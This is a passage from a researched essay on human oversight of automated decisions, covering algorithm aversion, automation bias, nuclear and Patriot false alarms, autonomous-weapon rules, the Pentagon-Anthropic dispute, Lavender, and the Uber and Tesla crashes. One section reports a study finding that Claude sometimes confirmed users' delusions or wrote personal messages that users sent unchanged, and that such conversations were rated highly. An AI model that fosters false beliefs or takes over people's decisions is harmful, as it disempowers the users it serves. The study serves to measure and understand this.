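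The evidence that merely choosing creates an illusion of control is now weak, since the original lottery had 53 participants and much larger experiments have failed to find the effect. Stronger evidence suggests that people feel in control when they already believe that a button, a dial or a skill works. The patients believed in the dial because somebody had told them it worked. Loan officers may form a similar belief if their bank tells them that their approval protects it from bad loans, whether or not they ever stop one.

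### Paying to keep a decision

Researchers can measure how much people want control by what they will give up for it. But people often keep a decision for a practical reason, because they expect to make it well. Bartling, Fehr and Herz (2014), in *The Intrinsic Value of Decision Rights*, developed a method to separate this practical benefit from any value people place on the right to decide for its own sake. The large majority of their participants valued the right beyond its practical benefit.

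Owens, Grossman and Fackler (2014), in *The Control Premium*, measured a similar preference in money. Their participants chose whether to bet on themselves or on a partner to answer a quiz question correctly. Based on their own estimates of the odds, participants would have earned most by betting on themselves 56.4 percent of the time, but they did so 64.9 percent of the time. The average participant was willing to give up 8 to 15 percent of the expected earnings from these bets to keep control.

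In the working paper Owens, Grossman and Fackler (2012), most of the 108 participants looked at ten logic questions from their own quiz and ten from their partner's, for 15 seconds each, and estimated how likely the person taking that quiz was to get each one right. They then made ten choices between a $20 bet on one of their own answers and a $20 bet on one of their partner's. The screen showed their estimates again, but not the questions. Someone who gave herself a 50 percent chance and her partner 55 percent therefore knew that her partner was the better bet, and gave up $1 of expected earnings if she bet on herself.

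People were less willing to pay for control when it cost more. When the two estimates were more than 20 percentage points apart, they almost always took the better bet. When they took the worse bet, the estimates were usually within 10 points of each other. Of the 83 people who had a chance to bet on themselves at a cost, only 26 ever did. The overall effect was smaller in the working paper than in the published one, and some participants paid to avoid relying on themselves.

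Owens and colleagues distinguish this premium from Langer's illusion of control. A person under that illusion misjudges the odds and might change her mind if someone corrected them. A person who bets on herself at 50 percent when another bet offers 55 has already stated those odds. She is accepting a lower chance of winning in exchange for something she wants, so her choice is less clearly a mistake.

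People may want control because they want to rely on themselves. *On the roots of the intrinsic value of decision rights* (2020) describes experiments in France and Japan that tested three possible motives: power, independence from other people, and self-reliance. Only self-reliance had a significant effect in either country. That fits the quiz, where keeping control meant answering the question oneself. It also suggests that a credit officer who only approves the software's proposals would get little of the self-reliance that people in these experiments paid for. Yet when the alternative is an algorithm, people seem to settle for very little influence over the result.

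### Accepting an algorithm in return for a small adjustment

Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2015), in *Algorithm Aversion*, found that people avoid a forecasting algorithm after seeing it make mistakes, even if they have also seen it outperform a human forecaster. People lose confidence in an algorithm faster than in a person who makes the same mistake. Most participants who had not seen the algorithm perform chose to use it, so the finding is narrower than a general distrust of machines. Logg, Minson and Moore (2019), in *Algorithm Appreciation*, also argue that people often prefer algorithmic judgement to human judgement.

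The same team then looked for a way to overcome the aversion. In *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion*, Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2016) asked 288 people to predict how 20 high school students had ranked on a mathematics test, from 0 to 100. They could use a statistical model, and the researchers told them its predictions were off by 17.5 points on average. Accurate predictions earned a bonus of up to $5.

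Some participants had to choose between their own predictions and the model's, with no changes allowed. Only 32 percent of them chose the model. When people could adjust each of the model's predictions by up to 10 points, 76 percent chose it. When they could overrule it on 10 of the 20 students, 73 percent chose it.

A second experiment, with 816 people, tested how small the allowed adjustment could be. When people could not adjust the model's predictions, 47 percent chose to use it. That rose to 71 percent when they could adjust predictions by up to 10 points, and was the same with a limit of 5. With a limit of 2 points it was 68 percent, which was not significantly different. People in that last group who chose the model changed its predictions by 1.33 points on average, less than the 2 points allowed.

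A two-point adjustment is small compared with an average error of 17.5 and would rarely correct a serious mistake. The participants knew the limit when they chose, so they may have had no illusion about how much they could change. One explanation, from *Don't patronize me!*, a study of preferences for authorship, is that people want to be an author of the result and that a small contribution is enough.

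 The same wish, according to *Don't patronize me!*, could explain why people pay to keep decisions from other people.

In these experiments, people who could slightly adjust the model made smaller errors and earned more, because more of them used it. In a third experiment, people who could adjust the model were more satisfied with the process, more likely to think the model was better than they were, and more likely to choose an algorithm again. But this greater willingness to use advice does not depend on its quality. In a supplementary study, people were also more willing to use the predictions of an earlier participant, who was not an expert, if they could modify them.

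An employer could therefore win acceptance for an automated system while leaving almost all of the system's decisions unchanged. Suppose the bank lets its officers move the software's estimate of default risk up or down by as much as 0.2 percentage points, and still lends to everyone below 5 percent. The bakery, at 3 percent, gets its loan whatever the officer does. The adjustment can change the outcome only for applicants between 4.8 and 5.2 percent. If one application in 50 falls in that range, the officer can alter every estimate but cannot change the decision on 98 percent of applications.

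### When wanting control is sensible

The wish for control can still be rational. People can learn from making decisions and seeing the results, and Bainbridge's operators lost their skill because they no longer did this. Someone who will take the blame for a bad loan has good reason to want the power to refuse it. The power to overrule a machine can be valuable even if a person rarely uses it, because a case may arise that the machine's designers did not foresee.

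The value of the power to refuse a recommendation depends on whether the person can tell a bad recommendation from a good one. Suppose software recommends 1,000 loans, of which 10 will each lose the bank £10,000 and the rest will each earn it £1,000. An officer who refuses 30 loans, including five of the bad ones, saves £50,000 and forgoes £25,000, leaving the bank £25,000 better off. An officer who refuses 30 at random catches 0.3 bad loans on average, which saves £3,000 and forgoes £29,700, leaving the bank £26,700 worse off than if the officer had no power to refuse.

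Dietvorst and colleagues cite several studies in which people's adjustments made an algorithm's forecasts worse, which is an argument for tight limits on adjustments. But tighter limits also do less to satisfy the sensible reasons for wanting control. A loan officer who can move an estimate by only 0.2 points cannot stop a disastrous loan, and may still have to answer for it. The experiments suggest that this officer could be about as willing to accept the system as one with much more power to change its estimates. If so, the wish for control suggests that people will keep some part in final decisions, but it is a poor guide to how much they will be able to change.

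### Failing to notice an influence

A loan officer with full power to refuse an application may still be following the software more closely than they realise. In the 1980s, Gregory Northcraft and Margaret Neale tested how well estate agents recognise this kind of influence when they value houses (Requarth, 2026, *Why expertise won't protect you from AI's influence*). They gave agents and undergraduates property listings with altered asking prices. The agents averaged seven to nine years' experience, but the asking price influenced their valuations as strongly as it did the students'.

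The students admitted that the asking price had influenced them, but the agents largely denied it and said they had relied on the property's features, the neighbourhood and their professional judgement. Using the asking price was reasonable, since it is usually a good clue to what a house is worth. But the agents gave a wrong account of how they had reached their valuations, and their experience seems to have made that account more convincing.

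A bank may therefore learn little by asking its officers whether they think for themselves. It would learn more by repeating the experiment, giving officers the same past applications with different risk estimates and measuring how far their decisions move.

Requarth also describes more recent experiments with AI. In one, published in March 2026, people wrote essays on contentious subjects such as the death penalty with biased autocomplete suggestions. Their opinions moved towards the suggestions, and most did not notice. Neither warning them beforehand nor explaining the bias afterwards made a difference. In a 2025 experiment, people used ChatGPT to answer questions from a law school admission test. Those who knew more about AI were more confident about how they had done, but judged their performance less accurately.

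These experiments do not show that experts using AI in their own field are equally unaware. Requarth notes that nobody has yet followed scientists over time to find out. A specialist may well spot a factually wrong suggestion, but Requarth worries that a person can reject every suggestion and still end up working on different questions, because the AI's comments have changed what seems important. Approving or rejecting each suggestion does not protect against this shift, which may also help explain why analysts who directed AI agents felt they owned recommendations an agent had shaped.

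### Handing over personal decisions

Most of these experiments lasted an hour or less. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) instead studied ordinary use of Claude, a chatbot made by Anthropic, where two of the four authors work. They used AI models to classify 1.5 million conversations from one week in December 2025, so that researchers did not have to read users' messages.

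Under one definition, a person is disempowered to the extent that their beliefs are inaccurate, their value judgements are not really their own, or their actions do not fit their values. For example, someone who wants to protect a forest but is short of time might ask an AI to draft a public comment. If the draft misstates their position and they submit it, their action does not fit their values, even though they made the final decision to send it. Taking advice is not disempowering by this definition, and neither is losing a skill that the person no longer needs.

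A transcript rarely shows what somebody truly values, so the researchers mainly measured the *potential* for disempowerment. They rated each conversation from "none" to "severe" on separate scales for beliefs, values and actions. A severe rating for beliefs could mean that Claude had confirmed a delusion. A severe rating for values meant that the user systematically left moral judgements to Claude, and a severe rating for actions meant that the user handed over many decisions in different parts of life.

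Anthropic reports severe potential in about 1 conversation in 1,300 for beliefs, 1 in 2,100 for values and 1 in 6,000 for actions. Mild cases were much more common, at 1 in 50 to 1 in 70. Sharma and colleagues found moderate or severe potential in about 8 percent of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, but in under 1 percent of those about software development.

Some users asked Claude what to say to a romantic partner or a relative, received a complete message, and sent it with little or no change. In one group of conversations, Claude specified how many hours to wait before replying. The users kept the final decision, since they pressed "send", but Claude had made most of the choices that went into it. Some regretted the result at once, and the researchers recorded phrases such as "it wasn't me". Users had usually asked for this help, and Claude seldom had to persuade them to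 accept it.

The researchers also examined more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated with a thumbs up or thumbs down. Those with moderate or severe potential for disempowerment got a higher share of thumbs up than average. The ratings measure satisfaction rather than a feeling of control, and people who rate conversations may not be typical users, but the result still suggests that people often don't experience handing over a decision as a loss. That could be a problem for AI companies that train models on users' approval. In a separate test, however, an Anthropic model trained to predict which answers people prefer neither clearly favoured nor discouraged disempowering answers.

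Users rated conversations lower than average when there were signs, often expressions of regret, that they had acted against their own values or judgement. Users who had adopted false beliefs and apparently acted on them mostly expressed no regret, and they still rated their conversations higher than average.

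## Human authority over weapons and nuclear launch, 1983 to 2026

Governments insist on human final decisions most openly for weapons, above all nuclear weapons. Defenders of this position often cite Stanislav Petrov, a lieutenant colonel in the Soviet Air Defence Forces. On the night of 26 September 1983, he was on duty at the command centre of a new satellite warning system when it reported that the United States had launched one intercontinental missile, then four more. Petrov was supposed to pass the warning up the chain of command, but he reported it as a false alarm.

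Petrov later explained that nobody would start a nuclear war with only five missiles. He also did not trust the new system, and ground radar had picked up nothing. He was still unsure, and put the odds that the alarm was real at about fifty-fifty. The alarm was false. Sunlight reflecting off high clouds had produced a signal like that of rocket engines.

Soviet leaders controlled the final decision, and nobody knows whether they would have launched if Petrov had passed the warning on. His job was to work out, at an earlier stage, what the information meant. People remember him partly because he guessed correctly. If the missiles had been real, his distrust of the warning would have used up some of the few minutes his superiors had.

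### The Patriot shootings of 2003

Twenty years later, in the Iraq war, American crews relied on another automated system that wrongly reported incoming missiles, and three airmen died. The system, Patriot, is an air defence system with a radar, launchers and a control van where operators watch a screen. Its software classifies what the radar detects, using categories that include aircraft, ballistic missiles and anti-radiation missiles, which home in on radars. In semi-automatic mode, an operator must approve each launch. In automatic mode, which suits very fast targets such as ballistic missiles, the system fires unless an operator stops it. These modes roughly match levels 5 and 6 of the ten-level scale.

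On 23 March 2003 a British Tornado was returning to its base in Kuwait. According to the British inquiry's 2004 report, a Patriot crew's screen showed an anti-radiation missile coming straight at them. They sent the electronic query that friendly aircraft answer automatically and got no reply, probably because the Tornado's equipment had lost power. The crew had about a minute to decide. They fired in self-defence, killing both men aboard.

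The inquiry found that Patriot crews learned to react quickly, engage early and trust the system. Their training covered generic threats rather than the ones Iraq posed, and it did not focus on recognising false alarms. The software also used very broad criteria to identify anti-radiation missiles. If the crew had waited, the software would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed.

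On 2 April, Patriot missiles shot down a US Navy F/A-18 Hornet and killed its pilot. According to *Army of None* (2018), by former Pentagon official Paul Scharre, the system had displayed a ballistic missile that did not exist. Headquarters told the crew to ready their launchers but did not tell them to fire. The system was in automatic mode, so it fired once the launchers were ready. A rule requiring human approval might have saved the Hornet, but it would not have saved the Tornado, because the Patriot crew in that case approved the launch.

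In 2005 a task force of the Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, described Patriot's operation as largely automatic and its operators as trained to trust the software. That approach might suit a heavy missile attack, but in Iraq coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties, while Patriot units engaged nine Iraqi ballistic missiles. If the software mistook one friendly flight in 10,000 for a missile, and every flight passed a Patriot radar once, it would raise about four false alarms alongside nine real ones, so nearly a third of its alarms would be false. An individual crew might see only one alarm in the whole war, too few to learn from experience how often alarms were false.

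The task force wanted operators to have more control, but John Hawley, an engineering psychologist at the US Army Research Laboratory, came to doubt that this would be enough. A general had asked him to find out why crews trusted Patriot so uncritically, and how to keep them vigilant through 23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic. In *Patriot Wars* (2017), Hawley blamed the Army for automating control functions without working out what the operators' job would then be, and for training them in routine drills. Tests had already shown that the software had trouble classifying targets. Like Bainbridge, he thought people were poorly suited to monitoring automation, and he argued that supervising Patriot takes more expertise than the Army had assumed.

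Petrov had more reason to doubt his warning than the Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado, so it would be unfair to conclude that he was wise and the Patriot crews were gullible. An attack with only five missiles made no sense, and he had a second set of sensors to consult. The Tornado crew's attackers had a single track on a screen, a poor link to headquarters and good reason to think they were about to die.

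### An experiment on who takes the advice

Earlier laboratory studies of automation bias mostly used small groups and seldom tested military tasks. In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, Horowitz and Kahn (2023) surveyed about 9,000 adults, 1,000 in each of nine countries including the United States, Russia and China. Participants had to say whether an aircraft belonged to their own military or an adversary's. After five practice rounds with feedback, they had seven or ten seconds to identify each of ten partly or wholly obscured aircraft.

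In most rounds, participants then received advice and could change their answer. The researchers randomly varied whether the advice came from an AI algorithm or a human analyst, whether the adviser had been extensively tested and trained or was still in training, and whether the advice was right. People changed their answers in 23 percent of the rounds with advice. They followed a fully trained human more often than a fully trained algorithm, but when the adviser was still in training, they followed the algorithm more often than the human.

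The main result was that people's chance of switching after advice from an algorithm varied with their background in AI, which Horowitz and Kahn measured with an index of knowledge, familiarity and experience. The estimated chance was 20 percent at the bottom of the index, peaked at 25 percent for people with a moderate background, and fell to 16 percent at the top. Horowitz and Kahn interpret this as a form of the Dunning-Kruger effect, in which people with a little knowledge are overconfident in it. In their view, complete beginners distrust AI, people with some background trust it too much, and those who know most are more discriminating.

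The measure doesn't fully support that interpretation. It counted a switch the same whether the advice was right or wrong, so the experts' lower rate may reflect better judgement or just more stubbornness. Only 25 of the 9,016 participants answered both knowledge questions fully correctly, so few people were near the top of the index. Participants also got an average of 2.65 of the five practice rounds right, when guessing would give 2.5, and people who are that close to guessing have good reason to take advice.

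Horowitz and Kahn argue that members of the public are suitable participants because fairly junior personnel would do this kind of identification, and ordinary people should do it in much the same way. But a survey participant faces no consequences for shooting down the wrong aircraft, and has not spent months in a unit that teaches its members to trust the system. The experiment is therefore better evidence that people's background affects how they use advice than of how often a trained crew would follow bad advice.

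### What the rules require

The Pentagon issued its rules for autonomous weapons, Directive 3000.09, in 2012 and updated them in January 2023. The directive defines an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, can select and attack targets without further human intervention. It does not ban such weapons, but it requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force".

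The Congressional Research Service's *Pentagon-Anthropic Dispute over Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026) explains that this phrase does not require a human in the loop, meaning a person who approves each strike. A person must assess the situation and decide how, when, where and why to use the weapon, which can then operate by itself. For example, a commander might send a drone to search a stretch of sea for enemy warships for six hours. The commander has exercised judgement by choosing the weapon, the area and the time. If the drone finds a ship in the fifth hour, the directive does not require anyone to confirm that it is a warship before the drone attacks.

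The directive requires senior officials to approve certain autonomous weapons before development and again before use. It exempts some supervised systems that defend bases and ships against sudden or overwhelming attacks, which is broadly what Patriot does. Congress has not written the directive's requirements into law, so the Pentagon can change them, but it must notify the defence committees within 30 days.

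On 16 November 2024, Joe Biden and Xi Jinping met in Lima and affirmed the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. It was the first such statement by the leaders of the United States and China. The statement is not a treaty, and it does not define human control or provide any way to check compliance.

It also covers only the decision, so a country could comply while software detected an attack, estimated its size and recommended a response. The 2022 US Nuclear Posture Review had gone further, promising to keep a human in the loop for all actions critical to "informing and executing" a president's decision to use nuclear weapons. Petrov's work would count as informing. A rule that covered only the launch order would have allowed the Soviet Union to replace him with a program that forwarded every alarm.

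Efforts to write binding international rules for autonomous weapons have made little progress. The talks take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, which has 128 parties and works by consensus, so any one of them can block an agreement. António Guterres, the UN secretary-general, set 2026 as the deadline for starting negotiations. Seven countries (Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama) proposed to begin them at the convention's review conference in Geneva that November.

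A week of UN talks on autonomous weapons ended on 21 November with an agreement to "elaborate" a possible accord by 2028, but no commitment to binding rules, according to ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026). Stanciuc (2026), in *‘You cannot hold a machine accountable’*, attributes the failure to Russia, while JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) blames both Russia and the United States. Bot Mutiny's *UN Autonomous Weapons Treaty Talks Collapse in Geneva* (2026), which relays the Guardian's reporting, says an overwhelming majority of the states there wanted a mandate to negotiate a binding treaty.

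### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

No treaty bans autonomous weapons and a US directive allows them, but Anthropic tried to set a stricter limit by contract. US defence and intelligence agencies had used its Claude models since 2024. According to the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), the Pentagon told Anthropic in autumn 2025 to remove its restrictions and allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop most of the restrictions but kept its bans on lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans.

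Anthropic's objection on weapons was mainly about reliability. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude could not yet carry out autonomous warfare reliably enough, given the harm a mistake could cause. He did not rule it out permanently, and said publicly that autonomous weapons "may prove critical for our national defense". Pete Hegseth, the defence secretary, called the company's concerns understandable but said its competitors would never hold a veto over his department. Amodei agreed that the military, not private companies, makes military decisions. They disagreed about whether a supplier could withhold its product from one kind of use.

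Because US policy does not require a person to approve each strike, "all lawful uses" could include weapons that choose their own targets. In April 2026 the Congressional Research Service noted that the Pentagon was not publicly known to be using Claude, or any comparable model, inside an autonomous weapon. The dispute was therefore about what the military might do later.

Hegseth gave Anthropic until 27 February 2026 to agree. It refused, President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using its products, and Hegseth designated it a supply chain risk under two different laws. Anthropic challenged both designations, with opposite results so far. On 27 August, Judge Rita Lin in California struck one down as unlawful retaliation for the company's public criticism. She found that Anthropic's restrictions were purely contractual, and that the company could not enforce them technically or directly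 see how the military used Claude.

On 25 September the appeals court in Washington voted two to one to uphold the other designation, under a 2018 law that defines risk more broadly. Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon's blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) quotes the majority's concern about "overly constrained AI models shutting down unexpectedly" during important operations. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) recounts that Anthropic denied having any remote switch, but the majority answered that the company shapes each new version through training. Judge Karen Henderson dissented, arguing that Congress had not meant the law to cover a contractor that openly enforces its own terms.

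On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, and the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* listed the case as ongoing in mid-November. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, thinks the full court will probably take it. The courts are deciding whether the government may exclude a supplier because of the supplier's terms, not whether a person must approve a strike.

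### Reviews of suggested targets in Gaza

Even where a person must approve a strike, that person may check very little. In April 2024, +972 Magazine and Local Call published accounts from six Israeli intelligence officers about a system called Lavender. According to the officers, it had marked as many as 37,000 Palestinians as suspected militants early in the war in Gaza. One said he spent about 20 seconds on each target, mainly to confirm that it was a man, and described himself as a stamp of approval. The officers also said the army knew the system was wrong in about 10 percent of cases.

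If those figures were right, about 3,700 of the people marked were not militants as the army defined them. Checking that a target was male would catch errors in which the system had marked a woman, but not those in which it had marked a man who shared a militant's name or had a militant's old phone. By this account, the officers had formal authority over each target, but in practice the software mostly determined who was targeted.

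The Israeli military denied using an AI system to identify militants or predict whether someone was one, and said Lavender was a database for cross-referencing intelligence sources. It said analysts had to examine each target independently and verify that it met the conditions in international law and the military's directives.

The officers were anonymous, and outsiders cannot check either account without the military's records. Even if Lavender is a database, people could still approve the suspects it lists too quickly. The most useful records would show how long analysts spent on each name, which sources they opened and how many names they rejected.

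### What a human decision is worth in seconds

A person's approval can improve on a machine's recommendation only if the person knows something that the machine has not taken into account. Suppose a Patriot crew sees a track that has a probability *q* of being a real missile. A real missile would kill five people at the battery if they held fire, while firing on a friendly aircraft would kill its crew of two. Firing costs fewer lives on average if

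5*q* > 2(1 − *q*)

which is true when *q* is above about 29 percent. If the crew's only evidence is a screen that shows a missile, they will put *q* well above that and fire, just as the automatic mode would. A crew who knew that Iraq had fired no missiles of that kind might put *q* at 5 percent and hold fire. But staff officers could have used the same knowledge days earlier, when they had time to think, by tightening the software's criteria.

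This is the best argument for the approach in Directive 3000.09, which allows people to exercise their judgement before the weapon is active. The approach's weakness is that commanders have to foresee what the weapon will encounter. Nobody at Petrov's command centre had planned for sunlight reflecting off clouds, and Petrov was useful because he could recognise that something did not fit.

Faster systems leave less time for that kind of recognition. Thom Hawkins, who works on AI for the US Army, warns in an essay for the Modern War Institute that commanders will have less time to understand a system's logic as decisions speed up. He adds that the person working with such a system rarely has the expertise to audit its output. Hawkins writes that the Army keeps a human in the loop whenever it uses autonomous systems, which is more than the directive requires. But a commander who cannot follow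 the system's reasoning can only accept its recommendation or reject it on instinct.

Some short reviews are avoidable, though. The people who fired on the Tornado believed that a missile was coming and that they had a minute to act. In the officers' account of Gaza, reviews were rushed largely because there were so many names and so much pressure for more targets, and commanders could have allowed more time by approving fewer strikes. The US military confirmed that it was using AI tools in the conflict with Iran and said that humans made the final decisions, according to Fox News' *US military confirms use of ‘advanced AI tools’ in Iran conflict*. That assurance would be more informative if the military also disclosed how long people spent on each decision and what evidence they had besides the software's.

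Physics limits the time for decisions about nuclear weapons. Ronald Reagan complained in his memoirs that a president would have six minutes to decide how to respond to a blip on a radar screen. The president would have formal authority over the launch but would depend on sensors and on officers like Petrov for almost all information about the attack. The United States seeks confirmation from two kinds of sensor that work in different ways, using satellites to detect the heat of a launch and radars to track the missiles. The master of the *Royal Majesty* had no such check, because the two displays he compared used the same receiver. A second sensor can give a president grounds to doubt the first if its report arrives within the six minutes.

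## Drivers who supervise an automated car, 2016 to 2026

Someone supervising a car that steers itself may have two seconds to notice that it is about to hit something, whereas a president might have six minutes to question a warning of nuclear attack. The person in the car usually has no training for the job beyond a driving licence.

How much a driver has to notice depends on the car's level of automation. SAE International, an engineering standards body, defines levels from 0, where a person does all the driving, to 5, where the car can drive itself anywhere. Levels 2 to 4 matter most here.

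| Level | Who watches the road | What happens when the system cannot cope |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | The driver | The driver must notice and act, often without a warning |
| 3 | The system | The system asks a person to take over |
| 4 | The system | The system brings the car to a safe stop by itself |

Level 2 is driver assistance. The car steers and controls its speed, but the driver must watch the road throughout and remains responsible for what the car does. Levels 3 and 4 are automated driving. The system does all the driving, but only on certain roads or in certain conditions. A person in a Level 3 car may watch a film but must be ready to drive when the system signals. United Nations rules for such systems normally give that person at least ten seconds to take over before the car begins to stop by itself.

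The levels describe what a system is designed to do, which can differ from what the person in the seat has to do. Companies developing driverless cars test them with an employee at the wheel, who has to watch the road as constantly as a Level 2 driver.

### The Tempe crash

On the night of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car struck and killed Elaine Herzberg, 49, as she pushed her bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The car was a Volvo SUV that Uber had fitted with its own experimental driving system. Rafaela Vasquez, a test operator, sat in the driver's seat. The NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) reconstructs the last six seconds from the car's logs and cameras.

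| Seconds before impact | The software | The operator |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | Has not detected Herzberg | Looks down towards the centre console |
| 5.6 | Detects her by radar and classifies her as a vehicle | Still looking down |
| 5.2 to 2.7 | Switches several times between "other" and "vehicle" | Still looking down |
| 2.6 | Classifies her as a bicycle, first as stationary, then as moving along the next lane | Still looking down |
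| 1.5 | Classifies her as "other", partly in the car's lane, and plans to steer around her | Still looking down |
| 1.2 | Classifies her as a bicycle in the car's path and holds back the brakes for one second | Looks up about a second before impact |
| 0.2 | Sounds an alarm and plans a gentle slowdown | Looking at the road |
| 0.02 | Disengages | Turns the steering wheel |

The car hit Herzberg at 39 mph, and Vasquez braked 0.7 seconds later.

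The sensors detected Herzberg in good time, but the software never correctly predicted her path. It based its predictions partly on an object's earlier positions, and it discarded those positions whenever it changed the object's classification. Each time it reclassified Herzberg, it therefore lost the record of her steady movement across the road. It treated objects classed as "other" as stationary and predicted that vehicles and bicycles would follow their lane. Uber had not designed the software to account for people crossing away from a crosswalk, although the company trained its operators to watch for them.

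Uber deliberately added the one-second delay because it worried that false alarms would make the car brake violently. In an emergency, the software waited while it checked the hazard or the operator took over, but it didn't alert the operator when the wait began. After that second, the car braked hard only if doing so could still prevent a crash. Otherwise, it sounded an alarm and slowed gently, even though harder braking would have made the impact less severe.

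Uber had also set the Volvo's factory emergency braking to switch off whenever Uber's system was driving, because the two sets of radar could interfere with each other. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of Herzberg's walk, assuming that its sensors worked perfectly. With the factory system on, the car avoided her in 17 and hit her at less than 10 mph in the other three.

The factory system was off and Uber had restrained its own system's braking, so the company was relying on Vasquez. Her phone had been streaming a television show for the whole trip. She looked down towards the console for 34 percent of the time the car was moving, and 23 times in the last three minutes. On her first lap of the route, she had looked down for 26.5 seconds straight, without incident, on the stretch of road where the crash later happened. The NTSB estimated that an attentive driver would have had two to four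 seconds to see Herzberg and start to respond in time to prevent the crash.

Until the previous autumn, Uber had put two people in each car, one to watch the road and the other to record unusual events on a laptop. It then gave both jobs to one person with a tablet, which allowed it to run more cars. The remaining operator no longer had a colleague who could help watch the road and might have objected to the phone, and sometimes had to look away from the road to use the tablet. Cameras filmed the operators, but supervisors rarely reviewed the video. When they did, between April 2017 and February 2018, they caught 18 operators breaking the phone rules and dismissed nine of them.

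The NTSB named Vasquez's failure to monitor the road as the probable cause. It also called her prolonged distraction "a typical effect of automation complacency" and found that Uber had done too little to recognise or control that risk. Her record and the 18 other cases suggest that the job itself contributed to the problem, in addition to any misconduct in streaming a television show at work. She had completed the route 73 times in autonomous mode, had never been reprimanded and had received a performance award. She also had less to do than the volunteers in the 1993 flight simulation, who neglected their gauges after about 20 minutes.

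### Who took the blame

A year after the crash, Polk (2019), a county attorney who had reviewed the case, wrote that there was "no basis for criminal liability" for Uber. She did not explain why in her letter, but she asked for an expert analysis of what the person in the driver's seat should have seen, because the video of the collision probably did not show the scene accurately. Uber had already settled with Herzberg's family and closed its Arizona testing programme, according to Fortune (2019).

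Prosecutors charged Vasquez with negligent homicide in September 2020. NHPR's *Backup driver of an autonomous Uber pleads guilty to endangerment* (2023) describes the hearing at which she pleaded guilty to the lesser charge of endangerment and received three years of supervised probation. Her lawyers said she had been looking at a work messaging program on a company phone while the show played on her own phone on the passenger seat. They also argued that Uber had made a crash inevitable by sending her out without a second employee. The prosecutor replied that keeping her eyes on the road was her "one job and one job only".

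Elish (2019), in *Moral Crumple Zones*, uses the crash as an example of a person with limited control over an automated system taking the blame for its failure. Elish calls this a moral crumple zone because the person protects the technology's reputation by absorbing blame, as a car's crumple zone protects the people inside by absorbing the force of a collision. Elish finds the same pattern after the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. News reports blamed the operators, although the control room had no gauge that directly showed the level of cooling water they were supposed to manage.

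Vasquez fits this description less well than the operators at Three Mile Island. She could see the road and had a working brake pedal, and the NTSB thought she would probably have had time to use it. But other people had decided to delay the car's braking, switch off the Volvo's system and remove the second operator, and none of them faced charges. Even when a court is right to punish the driver, it can leave most of the responsibility unexamined. Elish's argument is strongest on this point, because the driver had no control over those decisions.

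The idea also applies to people who buy their cars. Elish describes a lane-changing feature that Tesla proposed in 2015. The car would choose when to change lanes, but the driver would have to approve each change by tapping the turn signal. The tap would take almost no judgement, but it would make the lane change the driver's decision.

### Tesla's crashes

Vasquez had three weeks of training, while Tesla's customers got an on-screen warning about Autopilot, a Level 2 system that combines automatic steering with cruise control. In May 2016, Joshua Brown was using Autopilot on a highway near Williston, Florida, when his Model S drove into a truck that was crossing the road. Neither he nor the car braked, and he died. The car had detected his hands on the wheel for 25 seconds during about 37 minutes of Autopilot use.

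In March 2018, five days after the Tempe crash, Autopilot steered Walter Huang's Model X into a highway barrier in Mountain View, California, killing him. Huang had probably been playing a game on his phone. A year later, Jeremy Banner died in Delray Beach, Florida, when his Model 3 hit a crossing truck, much as Brown's car had. The NTSB found that all three drivers had relied too heavily on the automation.

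The U.S. National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) opened an investigation in August 2021 after Teslas on Autopilot hit emergency vehicles. NHTSA's *Additional Information Regarding EA22002* (2024) covers 956 crashes in which Autopilot was initially alleged to be in use. Investigators set aside 377 of them because another vehicle was at fault, Autopilot was not fully engaged or the evidence was unclear. In 211 others, the front of the Tesla hit a vehicle, person or object in its path, and those crashes killed 14 people.

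For 109 of the frontal crashes, investigators could work out how long an attentive driver would have been able to see the hazard. It was visible for at least five seconds in 59 of them, and for more than ten seconds in 19. In 82 percent of a group of 135 crashes, the driver did not brake or braked less than a second before impact.

These figures cover only crashes and leave out the times a driver noticed a hazard and braked, so they cannot show how often drivers stop watching or whether Autopilot is more dangerous than ordinary driving. Tesla's own crash rates do not show this either, because the company mostly receives data about crashes that set off airbags or similar devices, and only 18 percent of police-reported crashes involve airbags. There is much stronger evidence that many of the drivers who crashed had several seconds to act and did nothing.

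Some drivers may not have known that the car had stopped steering itself. In 55 of the crashes that NHTSA examined in detail, the driver seemed to have accidentally turned off the automatic steering by moving the wheel, while the cruise control stayed on. The car then drifted out of its lane at speed, and in 43 cases it crashed within five seconds. Other makers' systems paused while the driver steered, then resumed. Autopilot resisted the driver's steering and then turned off its own, which could discourage people from taking part in the driving.

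### How a car checks its driver

The drivers in the frontal crashes had met Tesla's standard for paying attention. For years, that standard depended mainly on a sensor in the steering column that measured torque, the slight twisting force of a hand on the wheel. A driver watching the road with a relaxed grip may apply too little force to register, while a driver reading a phone will pass by tugging the wheel every so often. Some owners hung weights on the wheel so that they didn't have to tug it.

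Camera systems come closer to measuring attention. A small camera tracks the driver's head position and gaze, often using infrared light so that it works in the dark. If the driver looks away for too long, the car shows a message, then adds a sound or vibration, and may slow down or stop. Many systems also temporarily block drivers who ignore repeated warnings from using the automation. General Motors has used a camera since 2017 in Super Cruise, which lets drivers take their hands off the wheel on mapped highways. Tesla added camera monitoring in 2021.

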